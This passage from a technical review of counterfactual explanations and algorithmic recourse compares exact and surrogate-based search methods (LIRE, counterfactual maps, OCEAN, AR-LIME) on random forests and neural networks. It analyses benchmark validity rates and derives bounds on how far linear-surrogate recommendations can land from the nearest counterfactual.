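1. Run everyone in the available data through the forest and record the limits of the box that each person falls in.
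2. Keep the boxes with the favourable decision.
3. Compute the applicant's distance to each of them with the formula above.
4. Move her to the nearest point of the closest one.

LIRE searches only boxes that contain someone in the data, so there are never more boxes than people, and the search is short and takes a predictable amount of time. The answer always flips the forest's decision, because the decision is the same everywhere in a box. But if the nearest approving box contains nobody, LIRE returns a more distant counterfactual. With a linear surrogate, the search finds the surrogate's nearest counterfactual, but that change may not flip the forest's decision.

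In the three-tree example, LIRE finds the change of 0.2 only if at least one person in the data has an income from 3 to below 5 and savings of at least 2. Suppose that person has an income of 4 and savings of 2.5. Copying their data would require the applicant to make a change of 1.7, which shows the advantage of searching boxes instead of people. If the data had nobody in that box, LIRE would return the option of raising her income to 5.

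Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada measured the gap on random forests of 100 fully grown trees, for ten people per dataset. They used OCEAN to find the true minimum where it could finish.

| Dataset | Average leaves per tree | LIRE's distance as a multiple of the minimum, Euclidean | The same, sum of absolute changes | OCEAN's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 52 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2 and 5 seconds |
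| Climate simulations | 49 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 seconds |
| Spam e-mail | 596 | 11 | unknown | 76 seconds, then over 500 |

On the five remaining datasets, OCEAN didn't finish within 500 seconds, so nobody knows how far LIRE's answers were from the minimum. LIRE took at most 1.3 seconds, even with 1,000 trees and 2,400 features. The closest real person with the desired decision was between 1.1 and 27 times as far away as LIRE's answer.

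These results are consistent with Parmentier and Vidal's. Both papers use the spam data, on which OCEAN took under three seconds when the trees had at most 32 leaves. Fully grown trees had nearly 600 leaves. The gap also widens as a forest gains trees, because the total number of boxes keeps growing but the number containing people is limited.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada defend the larger distances by describing LIRE as an exact search under a plausibility constraint, since people like those in the data are more likely to exist. But the constraint is weak, because LIRE moves the applicant to the edge of the box, which may be far from the person in the data whose presence made the box eligible. In the example, one person with income 4.9 and savings of 50 would be enough to make income 3 and savings 2 count as realistic.

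LIRE also can't certify infeasibility. If the applicant's action set rules out every box that contains a person, she may still be able to get approved by moving to an empty box.

### A map of every box

Exact programs start from scratch for each applicant, even though the forest stays the same. In *Counterfactual Maps*, released in February 2026, Khouna and colleagues do most of the computation once, by converting the forest into a list of boxes that covers all possible inputs. They then answer each query by looking up the nearest box with the desired decision.

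The leaves overlap in too many boxes to list, but many neighbouring boxes have the same decision and can be merged. Khouna and colleagues use a method that Vidal and Schiffer published in 2020, which turns a forest into a single tree that makes the same decision on every input. The six boxes of the example become four, because savings make no difference when income is below 3 or at least 5. A slower version of the method finds the smallest possible list of boxes. Khouna and colleagues chose a faster version, which may leave some boxes unmerged but still matches the forest's decision on every input.

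They then sort the boxes for each decision into a KD-tree, a hierarchy of groups in which every group has an outer box that encloses all its members. No member can be closer to the applicant than the outer box is. The search repeatedly opens the closest unopened group and keeps the closest box found so far. It stops when every unopened group is at least as far away as that box. No unexamined box can then be closer, so the answer is a nearest counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues prove this for the sum of absolute changes, Euclidean distance, the largest single change and the distances between them.

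The search skips nearly all of the hierarchy's nodes. For forests of 100 trees on breast cancer data, an average query visited 2,700 of about 2.5 million.

The February paper compares the map with OCEAN and LIRE on forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. All times are in seconds, and the totals include preparation.

| Dataset | Building the map | Map, 1,000 answers | OCEAN, 1,000 answers | LIRE, 1,000 answers | LIRE's distance ÷ minimum |
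|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8.8 | 14.1 | 1,368 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| COMPAS (bail) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 993 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| FICO (credit) | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2,215 | 33.6 | 1.2 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 234 | 246 | 12,664 | 9.7 | 10.2 |

Once the map is built, finding an answer takes about 0.6 to 11 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 13 seconds for OCEAN. On the diabetes data, where the map takes longest to build, OCEAN is much quicker for a single person, but the map saves time overall after fewer than twenty people.

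LIRE's figure of 10.2 on the diabetes data probably makes it look worse than it is. The researchers wanted 1,000 queries per forest, but the test set had only about 150 people, so they used random inputs for the rest, and these can be far from any real person's data. A later version of the paper gives 2.4 for forests of the same size. On the bail and credit data, where the test sets were large enough, the two versions differ by at most 0.2. The later version also includes EECE, a 2025 heuristic that combines feature tweaking with LIRE's populated boxes. EECE's changes on the diabetes data were 1.1 times the minimum.

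The map's size and the time needed to build it depend more on the features than on the number of people. All eight features in the diabetes data are numerical, with many thresholds each, and the hierarchy takes up 3.2 gigabytes. The bail data have only categorical and yes/no features, and the hierarchy needs just 280 nodes. With 1,000 trees of depth 10, building the map took nearly two hours on the breast cancer data and 1.6 seconds on the bail data. A bank would have to rebuild the map whenever it retrained the forest.

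The map allows each feature its own weight, and the bounds hold for any weights, so applicants who weight the features differently can share one map. Rules that link features are harder to handle. If a rise in education must come with a rise in age, the nearest permitted point of a box can no longer be found one feature at a time. OCEAN can include such a rule as another linear constraint.

For forests whose full map would take too much computation, the later version limits the number of regions it certifies. It starts with large regions, giving priority to those that contain the most people, and tries to prove that the forest makes one decision throughout each region. To do so, it takes the least favourable leaf that anyone in the region could reach in each tree. If the total still favours approval, the whole region is approving. In the example, income of at least 5 secures two votes whatever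 the savings are, so the proof succeeds at once. When a proof fails, the method splits the region and tries again, until it has certified the chosen number of regions. It keeps the rest as unresolved.

An applicant then has a distance U to the nearest certified approving box and a distance L to the nearest unresolved region. If U is no greater than L, she has the nearest counterfactual. If U is greater, the change that takes her to that box still works, and the least possible distance lies between L and U. With a budget of a million boxes, every answer in the tests was provably nearest, and the map that had taken two hours took three minutes. With 10,000 boxes, preparing 1,000 trees of depth 10 on the diabetes data took 51 seconds instead of 37 minutes, but none of the answers was proven to be nearest, and the changes averaged 1.74 times the minimum.

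## Do changes found on a surrogate flip the real model?

An exact search of a network or a forest returns only changes that flip the real decision, except when the solver makes rounding errors. Khouna and colleagues don't compare their map with OCEAN on validity, because both methods always return valid changes. A search on a linear surrogate has no such guarantee, and in published tests it has succeeded for anywhere from none to almost all of the people. The linear approximation causes many of the failures, but some come from how researchers set up the search afterwards.

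### AR-LIME and AR-KMeans in 2020

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested both methods on three datasets: COMPAS, with 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida; German credit, with 1,000 loan applicants; and a bail dataset with 18,876 defendants. They trained each model on half of the people and used the other half to compute and check the recourse. They measured the share of people with an unfavourable decision who would get the favourable one by following the advice. As a control, they ran AR directly on two linear models. The table also includes AReS, their own method, which searches the real model for rules that cover whole groups.

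| Model | Method | COMPAS | German credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 3 layers | AR-LIME | 99.4% | 10.3% | 92.2% |
| | AR-KMeans | 57.8% | 48.7% | 88.0% |
| | AReS | 99.4% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
| Network, 5 layers | AR-LIME | 99.7% | 0% | 84.5% |
| | AR-KMeans | 65.9% | 47.1% | 92.3% |
| | AReS | 98.7% | 83.0% | 96.2% |
| Random forest | AR-LIME | 65.9% | 26.3% | 90.5% |
| | AR-KMeans | 60.5% | 16.0% | 92.0% |
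| | AReS | 72.4% | 39.9% | 97.1% |
| Boosted trees | AR-LIME | 21.6% | 8.0% | 69.2% |
| | AR-KMeans | 60.1% | 22.3% | 93.0% |
| | AReS | 76.2% | 58.3% | 97.8% |
| Logistic regression | AR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Support vector machine | AR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AR's perfect scores on the linear models show that the integer program and its settings worked in this study. Its failures on the other models must therefore come from the linear approximation or from a shortage of changes that would work. If both methods allowed the same changes, a shortage can explain little for the three-layer network on German credit, because AReS found a working change for 78 per cent of people. It could explain more for the random forest, where AReS found one for only 40 per cent. The study did not include an exact search, so the number of people who had recourse is unknown.

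The measure also combines validity with coverage. Its denominator is everyone with an unfavourable decision, so a person who gets no advice counts as a failure. The 0 per cent for the five-layer network could mean that AR-LIME's changes all failed, or that AR found nothing to recommend.

AR-KMeans beat AR-LIME in seven of the twelve comparisons, although it gives everyone in a group the same coefficients. Its largest advantage was on German credit with the five-layer network, where it scored 47 per cent and AR-LIME scored zero. AR-KMeans may do better because it fits its regressions to real people, including some whom the model approves, while most of LIME's samples may fall on the applicant's side of the boundary. Rawal and Lakkaraju didn't test this explanation.

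Inaccurate surrogates can also mislead auditors. In a study with 36 participants, Rawal and Lakkaraju built racial bias into a network and a logistic regression. For the logistic regression, 89 per cent of participants detected the bias, whether they saw averages of AR-LIME's advice or a summary from AReS. For the network, 44 per cent detected it with AR-LIME and 89 per cent with AReS. Each percentage probably comes from a group of nine participants.

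### The control in the CARLA benchmark

In 2021, Pawelczyk and colleagues reported much lower success rates for AR-LIME. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units, on each of the Adult census data, COMPAS, and Give Me Some Credit, a set of 150,000 borrowers from a 2011 competition. AR-LIME's changes flipped the network's decision for 28 per cent of people on Adult and 7 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. Eight of the nine other methods succeeded for at least 93 per cent of people on every dataset, while the ninth, Wachter's gradient method, fell to 50 per cent on Adult.

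These figures seem to count heavily against linear surrogates, but AR also did badly on the logistic regression, where it had nothing to approximate.

| Dataset | AR-LIME, network | AR, logistic regression | GrowingSpheres, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 7% | 39% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 53% | 0% | 100% |

On a linear model, AR should either find a change that works for each person or prove that no permitted change does. A lack of recourse can't explain most of AR's failures, because GrowingSpheres found a working change for everyone. Its changes altered an average of 0.10 protected features per person on Adult, 0.17 on Give Me Some Credit and 0.02 on COMPAS, so at least 90, 83 and 98 per cent of people, respectively, had recourse that left protected features such as age and sex alone. AR may have had tighter limits on the size or direction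 of changes, but those limits are part of the search settings.

There are also signs of implementation errors. AR never changes a feature that its action set holds fixed, yet its recommendations for the logistic regressions changed an average of 0.13 protected features per person on Adult and 0.14 on Give Me Some Credit. Pawelczyk and colleagues also mention, for AR and AR-LIME together, that the top-ranked action often failed to flip the decision, so they had AR produce 150 actions per person and searched those for one that worked. On a linear model, the top-ranked action can't fail if AR has the right weights, intercept and threshold.

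Part of AR-LIME's poor result in CARLA therefore comes from the settings or the implementation. The rest cannot be estimated by dividing AR-LIME's success rate by AR's, which gives 54 per cent for Adult and 18 per cent for Give Me Some Credit. On COMPAS, AR-LIME succeeded for 53 per cent of people on the network, but AR succeeded for nobody on the linear model. Rawal and Lakkaraju had reported 100 per cent for AR on a logistic regression trained on COMPAS. CARLA's figures are best read as a lower limit on what a careful implementation of AR-LIME could achieve.

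In the 2023 tests of boundary-fitted planes, LIME's success rate on small-business loans was far higher with the closed formula than with AR. This also suggests that the search method matters, although the formula allowed changes that AR excluded.

### Plans of five changes

Bui, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022), in *Counterfactual Plans Under Distributional Ambiguity*, studied plans, which are sets of alternative changes a person can choose from. A plan is valid only if every change in it works. Their method, COPA, looks for plans that are close to the person, varied, and likely to stay valid if a linear model's weights shift. To apply it to a network with hidden layers of 20, 50 and 20 units, they fitted a LIME surrogate to 5,000 samples around each person and used the surrogate to find plans. They compared COPA with DiCE, which doesn't need a surrogate, and with a correction method that adjusts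 some of the changes in DiCE's plans to make them safer according to the surrogate.

The table gives the share of people whose whole plan of five changes worked on the current network. COPA has three results per dataset, one for each setting tested.

| Method | German credit | Small-business loans | Student grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DiCE corrected with LIME | 67% | 100% | 100% |
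| COPA on LIME | 56%, 27%, 4% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 71%, 75%, 100% |

The correction on German credit is the clearest evidence against the surrogate. Nearly all of DiCE's plans worked before the correction, which was meant to make them safer but broke about a third of them. Bui and colleagues attribute this to LIME approximating the model poorly, and suggest using a surrogate that fits the decision boundary better or a mixture of several linear regressions. Their results for logistic regression support this explanation, since COPA needed no surrogate there and its plans worked on at least 99.7 per cent of the classifiers they trained on altered data.

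COPA's results also fit the idea that a local approximation gets worse with distance, but only on one dataset. On German credit, validity fell as the average distance of its changes rose from 0.22 to 0.43 to 0.67 across the three settings. On the student data, the setting with the largest changes was the only one where every plan worked.

Plan-level figures make individual changes look worse than they are. If the five changes succeeded or failed independently, a 4 per cent success rate for plans would mean a 53 per cent success rate for single changes. The German credit network was also a poor predictor. It ranked a random good borrower above a random bad one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent on the business loans and 95 per cent on the student data. A network that has learned mostly noise may have an irregular boundary that no plane fits well.

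### The 2026 benchmark

Ahmed and colleagues' RecourseBench comparison (June 2026) includes neither AR nor AR-LIME, so it doesn't retest the figures from 2020 and 2021. It does include two methods that search linear surrogates. These are CVAS, the boundary-fitted plane from 2023, and LARR, a method for recourse that stays valid when the model changes, which fits a linear surrogate around the person. The network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and each result covers at most 50 people.

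| Method | COMPAS, linear model | COMPAS, network | Give Me Some Credit, linear model | Give Me Some Credit, network | German credit, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| CVAS | 100% | 88% | 98% | 82% | 92% |
| Wachter's method | 100% | 74% | 100% | 70% | not reported |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer results support the older finding that success varies greatly between datasets, but they don't support the idea that linear surrogates always fail on some datasets. AR-LIME nearly always worked for networks on COMPAS in 2020 and almost never on German credit, while LARR did the reverse. On Give Me Some Credit, both surrogate methods did far better than the 7 per cent in CARLA, though the network and data preparation were different.

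Ahmed and colleagues take LARR's collapse on COMPAS as a sign that some methods depend on local linearity. That is plausible, but they ran LARR with a single untuned middle setting. Its score of exactly zero, on data where CVAS reached 88 per cent, could also come from a poor setting. Wachter's method, which follows the network's slopes, scored 26 and 30 percentage points lower on the network than on the linear model, so non-linear models also cause trouble for methods that don't fit a surrogate.

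### Errors in the fit

A poor choice of samples can make a surrogate inaccurate. LIME's default kernel width, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) used in its tests, is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features. With 20 features measured in standard deviations, the width is about 3.4. LIME's software takes the square root of the kernel formula given earlier, so a sample three standard deviations from the applicant still has 67 per cent of the weight of a sample at her position. Samples very unlike her therefore influence her coefficients. The paper's own method draws samples from a ball and fits a model made of several straight pieces instead of one. It had significantly lower errors than LIME on every dataset and type of model tested. Because the method changes both the sampling and the surrogate, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

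Too narrow a kernel can fail as well, as it did on forests, where every coefficient came out as zero.

Many samples may also describe people who couldn't exist. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added normally distributed noise to five numerical features of people in the Adult data and found that about 73 per cent of the resulting samples broke a physical limit. Most people in the data have no capital gains and no capital losses, so symmetrical noise makes each negative about half the time and at least one negative about three-quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. The model's outputs for such people may be arbitrary, but they still affect the surrogate's coefficients.

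The surrogate can also have the wrong intercept and so misjudge how far the applicant is from approval. The regression minimises average error over the samples, so it may not match the model at her position. In the earlier example of a network that adds 4·max(0, income − 1), the surrogate with a kernel width of 1 recommended raising income by 0.54, and the bank refused her again. Her real score was −2, but the surrogate put it at −1.60. If the analyst lowers the intercept to match the real score, the recommended rise becomes 0.68 and the bank approves her by a very small margin.

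Sometimes the surrogate and the model give the applicant different decisions even before she changes anything. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) treats an explanation as invalid when this happens, and corrects it by moving towards a nearby case where the two agree. But matching the surrogate to the applicant's current score isn't always right. A plane fitted at the decision boundary can place the boundary correctly even if its score for her is far off, and shifting the plane to correct that score would misplace the boundary.

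Dropping features to keep the surrogate short can cause an intercept error. Suppose the linear score is 2·income + savings − 4 and LIME drops savings. If savings average 1.5 in the samples, the regression adds that average to the intercept, and the surrogate becomes 2·income − 2.5. The applicant has savings of only 1, so her shortfall is 1.5 on the surrogate but 2 on the real model. The surrogate's recommendation, raising income by 0.75, leaves her real score at −0.5, even though the model is linear and the income coefficient is correct. If LIME drops every feature that she can change, AR reports that she has no recourse.

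Interactions between features can defeat a surrogate whose intercept and slopes are both correct. Suppose that raising income by u and savings by v gives an applicant the score

−1 + u + v − u·v

so that each improvement counts for less when the other is present. If the samples vary the two features independently and symmetrically around her, the product averages out and the regression returns −1 + u + v at any kernel width. Under Euclidean distance, the surrogate's nearest counterfactual raises both by 0.5. Her real score is then −0.25, and the bank refuses her. Raising either feature alone by 1 would have worked, so a test that changes one feature at a time would find no fault with this surrogate.

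### No margin for error

Even a very accurate surrogate can have low validity, because the nearest counterfactual lies exactly on the surrogate's boundary. The surrogate's score there is zero, so if it overestimates the real model's score by any amount, the real score is negative and the change fails. If the surrogate is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate there, half of its changes fail.

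The search can make this worse because it tends to pick features whose weights the surrogate overestimates. Suppose that ten features have the same true weight, that the surrogate's intercept is right, and that its estimate of each weight has a small independent error, equally likely to be too high or too low. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, the search picks the feature with the largest estimated weight. When that estimate is too high, the recommended change is too small. This would happen half the time with one feature, but with ten it would happen unless all ten estimates were too low, so about 999 in 1,000 recommended changes would fall short. Real features rarely have equal weights, and real errors are seldom independent, but this effect may be one reason why some success rates were close to zero.

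A safety margin helps with both problems. If the surrogate's errors at the end of the change are normally distributed around zero, requiring a surrogate score one standard deviation above the threshold means that 84 per cent of changes flip the real model, and two standard deviations raise this to 98 per cent. The applicant then has to make a larger change. Features that move in whole steps can provide a margin by accident, since AR often has to overshoot the threshold to reach the next permitted value. This may have helped AR-LIME on COMPAS, which has such features, including the number of earlier offences.

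### Why average fidelity is a poor guide

Researchers often judge surrogates by a single average. For example, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) measures LIME's fidelity as the share of variation in the model's output that the surrogate explains, averaged over all test cases. Such an average is a poor guide to validity, partly because it ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose two surrogates have the right slopes, but one is always 0.1 above the real score and the other always 0.1 below it. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, yet every nearest counterfactual from the first fails while every one from the second works.

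The average error can also hide large errors at the decision boundary. Burger trained a network on the half-moons data, chose 50 points where its probability was almost exactly 0.5, and fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 samples around each. The mean squared error in probability was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 within 0.3 of the chosen point, or a typical error of 0.33. Only about 4 per cent of the test samples were that close, so they barely affected the average. Compared with always predicting the average probability, the surrogate removed 74 per cent of the squared error across the neighbourhood, but only 26 per cent close to the boundary point.

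Surrogates with similar fidelity can also give different advice. For 250 people in the Adult data, Burger changed how LIME drew its samples around each person and refitted the surrogate to the same random forest. The coefficients changed, but the surrogate's average disagreement with the forest on new samples didn't change as much. AR ranks features by those coefficients, so two analysts whose surrogates have equally good fidelity scores could recommend changes to different features, and one change might work while the other fails.

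CLEAR's fidelity error is a better guide because it measures errors in the position of the boundary. However, querying the real model on each proposed change measures validity directly and takes only one query per person.

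## How far from the nearest counterfactual can a linear search land?

One query to the real model shows whether a proposed change works, but not whether a much smaller one would have worked. Suppose a search on a surrogate recommends that an applicant raise her income by $10,000, and the bank's model approves the result. An increase of $2,000 might also have been enough. How much an analyst can prove about the gap between the recommended change and the smallest sufficient one depends on the kind of model and on how far the applicant is from approval.

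### Scores that curve gently

Let s be the applicant's shortfall and G the length of the score's gradient at her position, which is the fastest the score can rise there per unit of Euclidean distance. Let L be the gradient's Lipschitz constant, the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. A linear model that matches the score and its gradient at her position puts the nearest counterfactual at distance s/G in the direction of the gradient. As before, the model's error at distance r from her position is at most L·r²/2.

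Whichever direction she takes, moving a distance r therefore raises her score by at most G·r + L·r²/2. She needs a gain of s. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives a distance below which no change can work:

least distance ≥ (√(G² + 2Ls) − G) / L

If she moves in the direction of the slope, her score rises by at least G·r − L·r²/2. This guaranteed gain peaks at G²/(2L), so it reaches s only if G² ≥ 2Ls. In that case

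least distance ≤ (G − √(G² − 2Ls)) / L

With G = 2, s = 1 and L = 1, the linear estimate is 0.5 and the true distance is between 0.449 and 0.586. The linear change may fail, because at distance 0.5 her score can still be up to 0.125 short. If she goes 0.586 in the same direction, approval is certain, and the change is at most 1.3 times the minimum. The limits spread apart quickly as the shortfall grows:

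| Shortfall s (G = 2, L = 1) | Lower limit | Linear estimate | Upper limit | Most the linear change can miss by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.828 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.162 | 1.5 | none | 1.125 |

The row for s = 2 is the most extreme case in which an upper limit still exists. There, the upper limit is twice the linear estimate and about 2.4 times the lower limit. Neither ratio exceeds these values as long as G² ≥ 2Ls.

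Raising L to 3 with s = 1 also removes the upper limit, because G² (4) is then less than 2Ls (6). A better proof couldn't restore the limit, because an applicant with these numbers may have no counterfactual at all. If the score starts at −1 with slope 2 and bends downwards at the maximum rate of 3, it never rises above −0.33. The lower limit, 0.387, still holds.

An action set forbids some changes, which can only make the nearest counterfactual more distant, so the lower limit still holds. The upper limit may not, because it relies on a move in one particular direction, and that move may require changes she can't make, such as becoming younger or opening half a bank account.

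The limits also depend on the scale of the score. Logistic regression has L = 0 on its linear score, so both limits equal s/G. On the probability scale, the same model's output is curved, so the limits differ even though the decision boundary is flat. This is another reason to undo a final S-shaped curve first.

### Where the curvature constant comes from

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive both formulas for image classifiers, where the distance is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. Their versions also cover other distances, with G measured in the dual norm.

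Sampling slopes can't establish L, because the slope may change fastest at an unsampled point. Entesari and colleagues instead compute a guaranteed upper limit on L, one layer at a time. If one stage of a network feeds into a second, the curvature of the two together is at most the first stage's curvature times the second's steepness, plus the second's curvature times the square of the first's steepness. This limit can be far above the true curvature because it assumes that every stage reaches its maximum steepness and curvature at the same time.

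In a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, for instance, each unit adds at most 0.0962 times its output weight times the squared length of its input weights to L. Ten units with output weights of 2 and input weights of length 1 give L ≤ 1.92. If G is 2, the upper limit on distance exists for shortfalls up to 1.04. With a hundred such units and the same G, it exists only for shortfalls up to 0.104, even if the units' curvatures mostly cancel out.

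Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer network to keep its curvature low and tested it on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. It classified 5,619 correctly, and the upper limit existed for 808 of these, about one in seven. Networks for tabular data are usually smaller, so the limit may exist for a larger share of their inputs, but the experiment included none.

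A limit on the score's curvature can sometimes prove that a boundary point is exactly the nearest. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, add a multiple of the score to half the squared distance from the starting point. If the multiple is small enough given the curvature limit, the sum is bowl-shaped and its lowest point is easy to find. The score is zero on the decision boundary, so the sum there equals half the squared distance. If the lowest point lies on the boundary, no other boundary point can be closer.

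This gives a test for a candidate found by any method. The line from the applicant to the candidate must run along the gradient at the candidate, and the distance times L must be no more than the gradient's length. On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Singla and Feizi found provably nearest points in 44 per cent of cases with two layers, 23 per cent with three and 20 per cent with four. They warn that the guarantees become vacuous when the computed curvature limits are much larger than the real curvature, a particular risk with deep networks.

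### Inside one linear region of a ReLU network

A ReLU network has no finite L, because its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Between those jumps it is exactly linear, and that gives a different test. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compare two distances:

- t, the linear estimate, which is the shortfall divided by the dual norm of the slope;
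- e, the distance to the edge of the current linear region. For each unit, the analyst divides the absolute value of its weighted sum by the dual norm of that sum's slope. The smallest result is e.

If t ≤ e, the linear answer is the nearest counterfactual. Every point closer than e is in the region, where the network and its linear model agree. The linear model approves nothing closer than t, so neither does the network. The network does approve the linear answer, because that point is in the region or on its edge. Computing both distances takes little more work than running the network once.

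If t is greater than e, we can conclude only that no counterfactual is closer than e. The applicant with income 0.5 and savings 1 shows how little this tells us about the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Each of the three networks below adds one term to 2·income + savings − 4. The term is zero at her position, and her shortfall and slope are the same in all three. Distances are Euclidean.

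| Added term | Distance to the region's edge | Linear estimate | True least distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·max(0, income − 1) | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.658 |
| −2·max(0, income − 1) | 0.5 | 0.894 | 1.118 |
| −2·max(0, 2·income + savings − 3.5) | 0.671 | 0.894 | no counterfactual exists |

In the third network, whatever she does, her score rises no higher than −0.5 before falling again. An applicant with the same income but savings of 2.5 has a shortfall of 0.5. The linear estimate for him is 0.224, which is well inside the region in the first two networks, so the linear answer is provably the nearest counterfactual in those two.

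Croce and colleagues trained nine image networks in the ordinary way, and the condition held for between 0 and 1.12 per cent of test images. They then added a training penalty that pushes the decision boundary and the edges of the linear regions away from the training examples. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on German traffic signs, the share rose from 1.12 to 99.97 per cent, and the test error fell slightly. The same kind of network reached only 0.2 per cent on handwritten digits, and a convolutional network for traffic signs stayed at zero.

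A lending model with twenty hidden units has far fewer edges than these networks, so the condition should hold for more of its applicants. A bank could check this with little computation, since the test needs no solver. However, the test requires the true slope, which only someone with the weights or very precise queries can obtain. The theorem doesn't cover a LIME surrogate fitted to samples from several regions, because its coefficients are averaged across them.

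### Forests

A random forest's score has zero slope inside each box and jumps at the box's edge, so neither G nor L gives a usable limit. From the applicant's position, we can conclude only that she must leave her box. In the three-tree forest, an applicant with income 2.9 and savings 1.9 is 0.1 from the closest edge and 0.2 from the nearest counterfactual.

A linear search can overshoot the nearest counterfactual by any factor. Suppose the applicant's income is 2.99 and her savings are 1.99. Raising each by 0.01 gets her approved, for a total change of 0.02. A linear search that changes only income has to raise it to 5, a change of 2.01, or about 100 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as her income and savings approach the two thresholds. The linear answer is valid in each case, so checking it on the forest doesn't reveal the overshoot.

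### Closing in from both sides

An analyst can still bound the excess distance for a particular applicant without finding the nearest counterfactual. Any permitted change that works on the real model, however it was found, has a size U that is an upper bound on the least distance. A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change works within some radius δ. With both bounds, the analyst knows that the change is at most U/δ times as large as necessary.

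For a ReLU network, a linear relaxation with no solution within δ proves that no counterfactual lies within δ. For example, a network might compute the score 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) + max(0, x₂ − 1) − 0.5 for an applicant with 0.9 on both features, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes. If a search finds that raising x₁ by 0.5 works, the nearest counterfactual is at most U = 0.5 away.

The analyst now restricts the total change to δ and replaces each unit with its triangle. The highest relaxed score comes from spending the whole change on x₁, and it equals

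2.5·(δ − 0.1) − 0.5

This is negative for every δ below 0.3, so no counterfactual is closer than 0.3, and the change of 0.5 is at most 1.67 times the minimum. Smaller steps in the same direction can be tested on the real network with one query each. A step of 0.35 produces a counterfactual but a step of 0.34 does not, which lowers the bound to 1.17 times the minimum.

The analyst removes the remaining doubt by considering inputs with the unit on x₂ off separately from those with it on. In each case the relaxed problem has no solution below 0.35, so 0.35 is the minimum. An exact solver does the same thing on a larger scale, so its work isn't wasted if it is stopped early. Mohammadi and colleagues search outwards in intervals, so if time runs out while the solver is working on distances from 0.2 to 0.4, it has already proved that no counterfactual is closer than 0.2.

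The width of such a bracket matters only relative to the distance itself. In the 2020 tests by Karimi and colleagues, MACE's search stopped when its upper and lower limits were within a chosen precision of each other, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 1. For forests on the credit data, a precision of 0.001 gave counterfactuals at an average of 39 per cent of the distance to the closest real person with the other decision. A precision of 0.00001 reduced this to 3 per cent, so many of the true distances were evidently smaller than 0.001.

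A solution to the relaxed problem may not work in the real model, so it can't replace a change that has been checked there. At δ = 0.3, one such solution raises x₁ to 1.2 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The relaxation allows the unit on x₂ to have an output of 0.1, which it doesn't have in the real model. The real score is −0.1, so the bank would refuse her.

For forests, the leaf test from the later version of the counterfactual map can prove that no counterfactual lies within δ if even the most favourable leaves within that distance add up to a refusal. In the three-tree example with income 2.9 and savings 1.9, the test proves that the nearest counterfactual is at least 0.1 away. It can't prove a higher limit because at 0.1 the first two trees could each switch their vote, and the test doesn't account for the two changes together exceeding that distance. Splitting the region and testing each part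 closes the gap between this limit and the true distance.

Without further work, a fitted surrogate gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The true distance may be larger, because the surrogate's counterfactual may fail on the real model, or smaller, because the surrogate may reject closer inputs that the real model approves. In the table of three networks, the linear estimate of 0.894 was too high for the first and too low for the second.

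A linear surrogate gives both a lower and an upper limit on the distance to the nearest counterfactual if an analyst can guarantee a maximum for its error. Suppose the surrogate puts a person's score 2 short of the decision threshold, has a slope of length √5, and is never wrong by more than 0.25 within a distance of 1.1. Then the nearest counterfactual is between 1.75/√5 = 0.783 and 2.25/√5 = 1.006 away. An average fidelity score can't guarantee that maximum error. To do so, the analyst has to bound the real model over the whole neighbourhood, using the same relaxations or exact encodings that would have bounded the distance directly.

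### Measured gaps

Direct measurements of how far surrogate answers are from the optimum are hard to find. The 2020 tests of AR-LIME, the CARLA benchmark and the 2023 tests of boundary-fitted planes all compared surrogates with other inexact methods. A simple experiment could measure the gap by running AR on a surrogate of a small network and an exact search on the network itself, with the same people, action set and distance function.

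Results on German credit give partial evidence. The gradient search found smaller changes there, on average, than the shifted boundary-fitted planes did. The smallest possible changes can be no larger than the ones it found, so the planes' changes were on average at least about 2.4 times as large as necessary, excluding the few that failed. Much of the excess was a deliberate safety margin.

Karimi and colleagues compared AR with an exact search, but only on logistic regressions, which AR can search without a surrogate. The exact answers were on average 42 per cent closer on the credit data, 10 per cent on the bail data and 5 per cent on the census data, measured by the sum of absolute changes. AR's grid may explain some of this gap. The researchers also had to round AR's answers to valid values afterwards, because its software didn't support every type of feature. Any excess distance in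 an AR-LIME pipeline will include these effects, so not all of it comes from the surrogate.

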